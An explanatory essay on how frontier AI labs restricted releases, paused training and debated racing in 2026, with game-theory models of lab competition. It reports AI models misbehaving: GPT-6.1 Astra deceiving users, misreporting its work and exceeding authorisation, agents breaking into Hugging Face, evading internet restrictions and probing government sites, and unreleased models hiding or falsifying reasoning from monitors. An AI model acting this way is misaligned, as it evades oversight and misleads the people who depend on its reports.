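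The claim about small steps is harder to apply, because a lab does not know how large a step is until it has tested the model. Claude Mythos Preview came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far better at hacking. OpenAI can reply that holding models back makes the eventual step larger. If frontier models gain about 15 points a year on a capabilities index, the public gets steps of about 2.5 points from a lab that releases a model every two months, but a single step of 15 points from a lab that releases one a year, without any practice on models of intermediate capability.

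Small steps can still add up to a fast pace, because each release shows rivals what is possible, gives them answers to train on and earns money for the next model. Google launched its own chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the manner of release might speed up the field. According to the GPT-4 system card, the forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the model more quietly, but OpenAI did not wait that long.

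Iterative deployment therefore works well for faults that people notice quickly and the lab can correct. It works poorly for an ability that can do serious harm the first time someone uses it, because the lab has to find that problem before release.

OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra so that businesses could fix vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It also gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Businesses had only a few days' head start, which is very little time to repair software, so most of the protection had to come from restricting access to those abilities.

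### Claude Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic gave defenders more time by offering Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, only to organisations that would use it to secure software. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source programs. Mythos Preview found thousands, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security, and could also write the code to exploit them. In tests, it reproduced and exploited known flaws at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

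The first users were 11 outside companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On the programme's page, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to give them up to $100 million in free use and to donate $4 million to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

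Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix as much as they could before attackers had a similar tool. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders had about six months, the short end of Graham's range.

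An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is sceptical of Anthropic. Every partner has staff and contractors who might leak their access, so adding partners protects more software but gives outsiders more ways to reach the model.

Anthropic opened a model of this class to the general public in June, four months after it first had one. In an October post defending the company's safety record, Dario Amodei wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”* that the delay was one of nine decisions Amodei listed as commercially costly but good for safety.

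How much Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos is hard to verify, and may be less than the remark suggests. Graham said in April that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of chips probably influenced the decision too. Anthropic could not meet demand for its existing models at the time, so it would have had to take chips for a public Mythos from other customers or from research. Anthropic also kept using the model itself, so its research still benefited even though it gave up part of its lead in what customers could buy.

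Critics have questioned how dangerous Mythos was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic did not compare the model with established tools for finding flaws in code or report how often it raised false alarms. Tech Trenches regards such warnings as marketing and notes that they have tended to coincide with product launches and fundraising. Mythos's lead on Epoch AI's hacking index shows that its hacking ability was real. An accurate warning can also be good for business, so its timing is weak evidence about whether the danger exists.

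### Claude Fable 5 and the filters around it

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use. A classifier checks each request before it reaches the model. If the request appears to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have turned on this fallback.

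Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. The filters must still affect many honest users. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier diverts 5% of all sessions, at most one in every 500 diverted sessions is malicious. Anthropic conceded at launch that the filters might block some harmless requests and promised improvements.

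The filters affect some users much more than others. A lawyer might never notice them, while a biologist paying for Fable would mostly get answers from Opus. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found refusal rates of nearly 100% on questions about biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable with the fallback scored 93%. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%.

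When Anthropic detected that someone was using Fable for research on language models, it weakened the answers without telling the user. After a backlash, it began to disclose these interventions but kept the restriction. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic justified the restriction on national security grounds, because foreign adversaries could use Claude to catch up with America. The article adds that a company has an obvious commercial reason to keep rivals from using its best tool. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind the restriction, because it serves both.

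Within about two weeks of Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, then released newer versions of both models.

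Soon after the government intervention affecting Anthropic, the Trump administration asked Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

The shutdown was the clearest demonstration so far that a lab can withdraw a hosted model, and it showed why customers might dislike that. Andrew Ng, who writes The Batch's opening letter, expects companies and governments to invest more in alternatives that nobody can switch off, such as models with published weights. If he is right, frequent withdrawals could push users towards these alternatives.

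### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google's restriction in the autumn was much shorter. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon as a model suited to coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google at first limited access to a small group of testers, trusted partners and government work while testing continued. Two weeks later it opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

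Users of the free Gemini app still had to wait, but that limit probably had more to do with money than with safety, since anyone could subscribe. Two weeks would have given defenders little time to repair software. They were more useful as a last round of testing, and can't have done Google much harm.

OpenAI went further on 28 September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what people had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" in these respects, as quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

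The model improved on GPT-6 Astra in other ways: it wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult jobs can also teach it to get around an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

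Anthropic's approach to Mythos would not have solved this problem, because filters and vetted customers protect against people who ask for something harmful. GPT-6.1 Astra could cause trouble for a well-meaning customer who makes an ordinary request, and that customer may not find out if the model's account of its work is false. The lab has to change the model itself. OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, so it did not lose the most expensive part. It released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned.

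### Why keeping a model internal does not make it safe

A lab that does not release a model can still use it. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Its staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release, so it was not a finished product held back for safety.

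Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and rivals from copying its answers. It does not prevent theft, because the weights are still on the lab's servers, and it does little to stop a model from acting against its instructions. An agent inside a lab may work close to the code, chips and data that will produce the next model. OpenAI's most serious incidents have involved models the public could not use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, for example, were running in an internal OpenAI test.

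Internal use may grow when a lab cancels a release. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 3% from customers' misuse and 2% from the lab's own use. Keeping the model internal lowers the total from about 5% to 2%. If the lab then uses the spare chips to run twice as many of its own agents, and the risk from internal use also doubles, the total rises to 4%. The lab has then lost most of the safety benefit of cancelling the release, and it has a stronger research tool than anyone outside.

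The public also learns less about a restricted model, because independent testers and users without access cannot examine it or report its faults. If a lab keeps improving its internal models while selling older ones, governments are left planning around what the older models can do.

### The debate among staff in November 2026

By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest models could ever be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

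Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be solved, others wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. Mills's two dozen sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. The companies have thousands of staff, so the sample is too small to show how common each view is. But the sources described specific problems, and several of these match what the labs have published about their own models.

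The case for internal use is strongest if the main danger is misuse, because a few thousand employees are easier to supervise than millions of customers. It is weaker if, as the sources suggest, researchers cannot reliably control the models in tests, because limiting access to employees does not solve that problem. Anthropic made the same point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

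Labs could also share what a model produces without giving people the model. One proposal would keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer outsiders narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Researchers warn that internal testing and use would still carry risks, according to Business Today's summary of the Axios report.

The approach has already worked in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and anyone can check the proof by computer without access to that model. Most other kinds of work are harder to check. A company that receives a large program or a drug design from a model it cannot examine has to trust the lab or test the result at length.

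Anthropic has since limited its own use of new models, as well as their release. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company will wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic is also delaying the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that Amodei's essay names nobody who will check whether the company waits.

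## Pausing and slowing training

Anthropic's two-week wait applies to models it has already trained. A lab can also hold up a model it is still building by postponing pretraining, halting reinforcement learning, suspending evaluations, or stopping its staff and agents from using the model internally. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic did all four in 2026, and press reports called nearly every case a pause.

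How much a pause improves safety depends on the training stage it covers. During pretraining, a model has no tools it could use to attack anything, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights. During reinforcement learning, the model runs code and uses tools over a huge number of attempts and can learn high-scoring tricks that nobody intended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their incidents that summer partly to this stage.

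Evaluations can be dangerous too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. But evaluations produce the evidence that a model is safe enough to continue with, so a lab that suspends them for long has little basis for deciding when to resume. Stopping internal use takes tools away from everyone in the company, including safety researchers.

Pacing is a broader idea than pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) explained that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This does not require a halt to training. A lab could pace its work for years without pausing, and a two-week pause in one run could leave it hardly any slower by the end of the year.

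| When (2026) | Company | What stopped or waited | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | The container service used for training | Agents had compromised research infrastructure |
| Two weeks in summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
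| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra outside high-security environments | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions |
| November to January or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next base model | No incident; a higher safety standard |

### OpenAI's summer halts

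OpenAI's first step, on 20 July, affected the most work. OpenAI shut down the service that supplied containers for training. Containers are closed-off workspaces on a server where programs can run, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks needs a great many of them. OpenAI brought the service back with much tighter restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows around them, OpenAI reported in September.

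The company also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called it "narrower than the word implies". The pause was over by the time the company announced it on 18 August, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company gave no date for starting it. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026).

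The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, drawing on a Guardian report, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Mia Glaese, a safety leader at the company, said it was still very far from normal.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted a single model, Astra, to environments with stronger security, and a significant number of jobs had to wait until engineers moved them there. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the restrictions should have delayed that work less than the rest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release Astra, and did so 27 days after imposing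 the restrictions.

### Where Astra's chips went

OpenAI published figures on how it used its chips in the week after 7 August. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These three numbers are enough to work out how large Astra's share had been. Call that share a, so that the other models had 1 − a. Astra lost 0.592a and the others gained 0.172(1 − a), which gives

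0.172(1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592a

and a is about 0.255. If the total before the restrictions was 100 units, the week looks like this:

| | Before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Astra had about a quarter of the chips used for this work and lost more than half of them, but the total used for the work fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers said they had found other uses for the computing power they could no longer put toward Astra.

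The lab still lost some value, because researchers had presumably put those chips on Astra expecting them to be more useful there. If an hour of computing on another model were worth 70% as much to OpenAI as an hour on Astra, the week's work would have lost about 8% of its value, even though the chips were almost as busy as before.

The figures cover a single week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. The week was also unusual because, between 20 July and 6 August, more than half of the computing power in Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. Part of what stopped on 7 August may therefore have been safety testing. A restriction that lasted for months might disrupt research more, as researchers ran out of good second choices, or less, as they reorganised their plans around other models.

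Even so, restricting one model will probably slow that model but do little to slow the lab as a whole. Methods that researchers test on other models will probably help the restricted one later. The July shutdown had a much greater effect on the total because it removed a service that many models needed. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what labs do with the chips that a restriction frees.

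### The September halt and what followed

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt development a few hours after disclosing on 25 September that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The halt lasted about six days counting from that decision, or 11 days counting from the chatbot incident.

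This halt covered more kinds of work than the two-week pause had. Researchers could not train or test the strongest models, or use them as agents on other projects. The halt did not cover less capable models or GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled on 28 September for separate reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The paused models were therefore more capable than the one OpenAI had planned to release next, and customers had no direct way to notice that work on them had stopped.

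By November OpenAI had made some of these emergency measures routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to customers. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI continually tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. The reviews can delay a model before anything goes wrong, whereas each of OpenAI's earlier halts began after an incident or a worrying test result.

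Smaller pauses can happen at any time. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. He expects AI progress to depend more and more on whether labs can trust their monitoring (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But he also thinks the need to build defences is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, which Kahn finds circular. Pachocki's two views are compatible if a lab can build defensive systems without first training the kind of model it is worried about, but a model that is good at finding security flaws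 is useful to both defenders and attackers.

### Anthropic's pause and its pretraining delay

Anthropic disclosed at the end of the summer that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the two incidents behind the decision, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic used part of the pause to build a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

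In another case, Anthropic reversed three days of Mythos training. Labs save copies of a model's weights during a run, so they can return to an earlier copy and retrain from there. Three days is a short delay, but unlike a pause, a reversal can remove what the model learned in that time.

On 30 November Amodei announced the longer delay, which moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model back at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

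Some of the work is meant to prevent theft. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and is replacing outside software components with its own, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This work suits the pretraining stage, when stolen weights are the main danger, and a thief who gets a base model can give it any further training they like.

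The next model may arrive less than six weeks late. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Anthropic's safety policy gives an example in which training methods become three times as efficient in a normal year. At that rate, they would become about 14% more efficient in six weeks. As a rough estimate, a run that would have taken 16 weeks in November would take about 14 weeks in January to get the same result, so the model would be finished about four weeks late instead of six. Anthropic could also run for the full 16 weeks and get a better model.

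Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is still much less time than he thinks would help most. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used it to improve alignment.

Others think even two years would be too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He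 adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What a 14-day wait can slow

Amodei compares the 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In his analogy, the chain reaction is recursive self-improvement.

Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the cost depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic then loses

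14 × (1.8 − 1.7) ÷ 1.8 = 0.8 days

of research at the new pace. If the new model would make research 3.4 times as fast, the same wait costs seven days. The rule is therefore cheap when models improve in small steps and expensive when one of them is a large jump, which is also when a lab most needs time to examine it.

A 14-day wait is a very loose limit on runaway progress. Even if each model had to be built by the one before it, a lab following the rule could complete 26 generations in a year. Amodei suggests that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and he wants a law that would start at 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six generations a year.

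The wait is longer than the 24 hours Anthropic set aside to review Claude Mythos Preview in February, but it restricts internal use less. The February review came before any wide internal use. Under the new rule, staff can immediately use a model for alignment, security and safety research, so a badly behaved model could still do damage in the first two weeks.

The exemption is also hard to apply. Suppose researchers use the new model to find training tasks in which models get high scores by cheating. Fixing those tasks makes the next model more honest, but also more capable, because it spends more of its training learning to do the work properly. Anthropic and its rivals could reasonably disagree about whether this is safety research or capabilities research.

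### Moving staff and chips to safety work

Slowing down helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He thinks current models offer plenty to study.

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the summer's incidents. Dozens of technical staff have since moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others will follow, including some who lead capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Reassigning staff this way slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research. It may also last longer than a pause, because researchers who have started new projects are harder to move back than chips.

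At OpenAI, working time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI reports that the growth picked up significantly after the July incident. The percentage doesn't show how large the effort was in January. If safety took up 10% of research time then and everything else grew by 30%, safety's share would have risen only to about 13%. The figure also covers only people's time, not agents' work.

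OpenAI has also shifted 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. A lab whose compute triples every year would regain that much in about two and a half to five weeks. The shift therefore delays other research about as much as a pause of that length would, but safety researchers keep the compute afterwards.

Monitoring takes up more compute than the two-week pause, and it does so for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) of the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a lab can therefore do about 17% fewer runs of the same size if it monitors them all.

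### Doubts about the delays

The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that a delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The delay was also already public by 30 November, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, among the risks to investors in its stock market prospectus.

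The October disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure is weaker evidence of how long the delay is, since a company can choose an ambitious original date without intending to mislead anyone.

Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's products came out on time. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. This is a fair criticism of the September essay, which did not visibly slow the company's releases, but not of the pretraining delay, because postponing a run in November could not have held up models that were already finished. Any effect on customers will come in 2027, when it will be hard to tell a delayed model from one released on schedule.

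Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day when MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes.

Amodei concedes some of the sceptics' case, presenting the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. To verify the measures, he proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts from organisations such as METR working inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. They could compare the original training schedule with the new one, or look up which jobs used a new model in its first 14 days. He suggests they could also judge what counts as safety research.

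Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for making the commitment but finds that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. He also objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would discover that he was wrong, which makes the promise to stop if he is wrong hard to rely on.

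OpenAI's best reply to doubts about its pauses is the data it published. Outsiders cannot verify its claim that the pauses greatly hindered and delayed its research, but it also disclosed that other models took up most of the chips freed by the Astra restrictions. A company interested only in looking cautious would have had little reason to publish that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wants slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders, and he thinks the labs have not yet used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

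## Competition and proposals for common limits

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported slowing AI development. Over the next two months all three companies released stronger models. Lab leaders usually explain this by saying that a lab achieves little by slowing down alone, because its rivals will carry on. Several have therefore proposed limits that would apply to every leading lab at once.

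### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has made the fullest case for staying near the front. Its case depends on four claims: that rivals would continue if Anthropic stopped, that a leading lab can raise standards across the industry, that safety researchers need the strongest models, and that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place.

If one lab stopped, its rivals would probably continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's plans. A stop by a lab in second place would not directly delay the frontier, but a stop by the leader can. If the leader is three months ahead when it stops, the frontier stays where it is for three months, or longer if the runner-up had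 been learning from the leader's products.

Some critics, who call their position SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), think the main benefit of stopping would be political. They argue that governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up billions of dollars because it considered its own product too dangerous. The mathematician Olle Häggström supports SURA, and argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also supports SURA, while fellow blogger Scott Alexander opposes it.

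Some good evidence supports the claim about raising standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the process a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Embedded evaluators are a clearer example because it happened in public. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

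Competitors have also influenced Anthropic, which withdrew its unconditional promise to pause because they might not stop. Amodei concedes that a lab can get others to raise their standards without being in the lead, though with less influence, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies on his blog, thezvi, that getting rivals to match Anthropic's standards is not worth a faster race if those standards are still far too low.

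Safety researchers' need for strong models doesn't mean that a careful lab has to be among the first to build the next one. In September Amodei described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well. If he is right, researchers could learn from today's models for a long time. The argument for being among the first is stronger for problems that appear only in more capable models, such as new ways of evading monitors.

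The last claim is the hardest to test, because every lab can make it. Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Amodei later left OpenAI to start a company that would put more weight on safety. Both new companies increased the competition.

A lab that is more careful than its rivals can still increase the overall risk by competing with them. Suppose a careless lab has a 20% chance of causing a disaster when it reaches some dangerous level of ability, and a careful lab has a 10% chance. If the careful lab joins the race and has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the competition also leaves both labs less time for testing and makes each 1.5 times as risky, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. In this example, the careful lab does more harm than good if competition raises each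 lab's risk by more than a third. Nobody has measured how much a careful lab's entry reduces the risk or how much the added competition increases it.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of agreement about what it should do.

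Amodei defended the strategy in an essay 12 days later. He admitted many mistakes but thought Anthropic's record supported it, because the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Such sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before money, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's existence reduces the overall risk from AI, which is what the strategy is supposed to do.

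### A game between two labs

Two labs can both want to slow down and still race each other. Suppose they compete for a market worth 100. If both slow down, they split it evenly and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing, so each can expect 45. If both race, they also split it evenly, but the chance of disaster is 40%, so each can expect 30. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, with a 25% chance of disaster, so the one that races can expect 60 and the other 15.

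| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B holds back, A gets 60 by racing and 45 by holding back. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 15 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both held back.

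A smaller reward for racing alone can lead both labs to hold back without any agreement. If customers distrusted a reckless lab so much that it took only 55 of the market, it could expect about 41, less than the 45 it would get by holding back. The rival that held back could expect about 34, more than the 30 it would get by joining the race.

Verification can also change the labs' incentives. If the labs agree to hold back under the original payoffs, inspectors might catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other lab to start racing too. A lab that cheats then gets 30 if caught and 60 if not, or 60 − 30q on average. Cheating is worse than holding back once q is above 50%. If a law adds a fine worth 20 for getting caught, that threshold falls to 30%, so a penalty can make up for imperfect inspection.

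Inspectors can't help if the labs never agree to common limits. If A expects B to race whatever happens, A still does better by racing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describe a similar difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

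Labs that compete over many generations of models can later punish one that cheats, which makes restraint easier. This stops working if one lab expects to gain a lead large enough to end the competition.

### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It concludes that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

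In the model, each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability equal to its s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

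The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the results are:

| What each team knows | Level of safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own skill | Half its skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | The leader chooses a level equal to its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

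A team that knows it is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without risking being overtaken by its rival. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%. A team that knows nothing about either team's skill has less reason to reduce safety, since a small reduction is unlikely to decide a race in which the teams' skills may differ widely.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster in this example, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With five teams that all know each other's skill, the chance rises from 42% to 67%. Less hostility lowers it, and with two teams the chance drops to 23% if e falls to 0.5.

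Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information generally increases the danger, but knowing only their own skill can be more dangerous for teams than also knowing each other's. If e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own skill and 67% when they also know each other's. It is lowest, at 50%, when they know neither.

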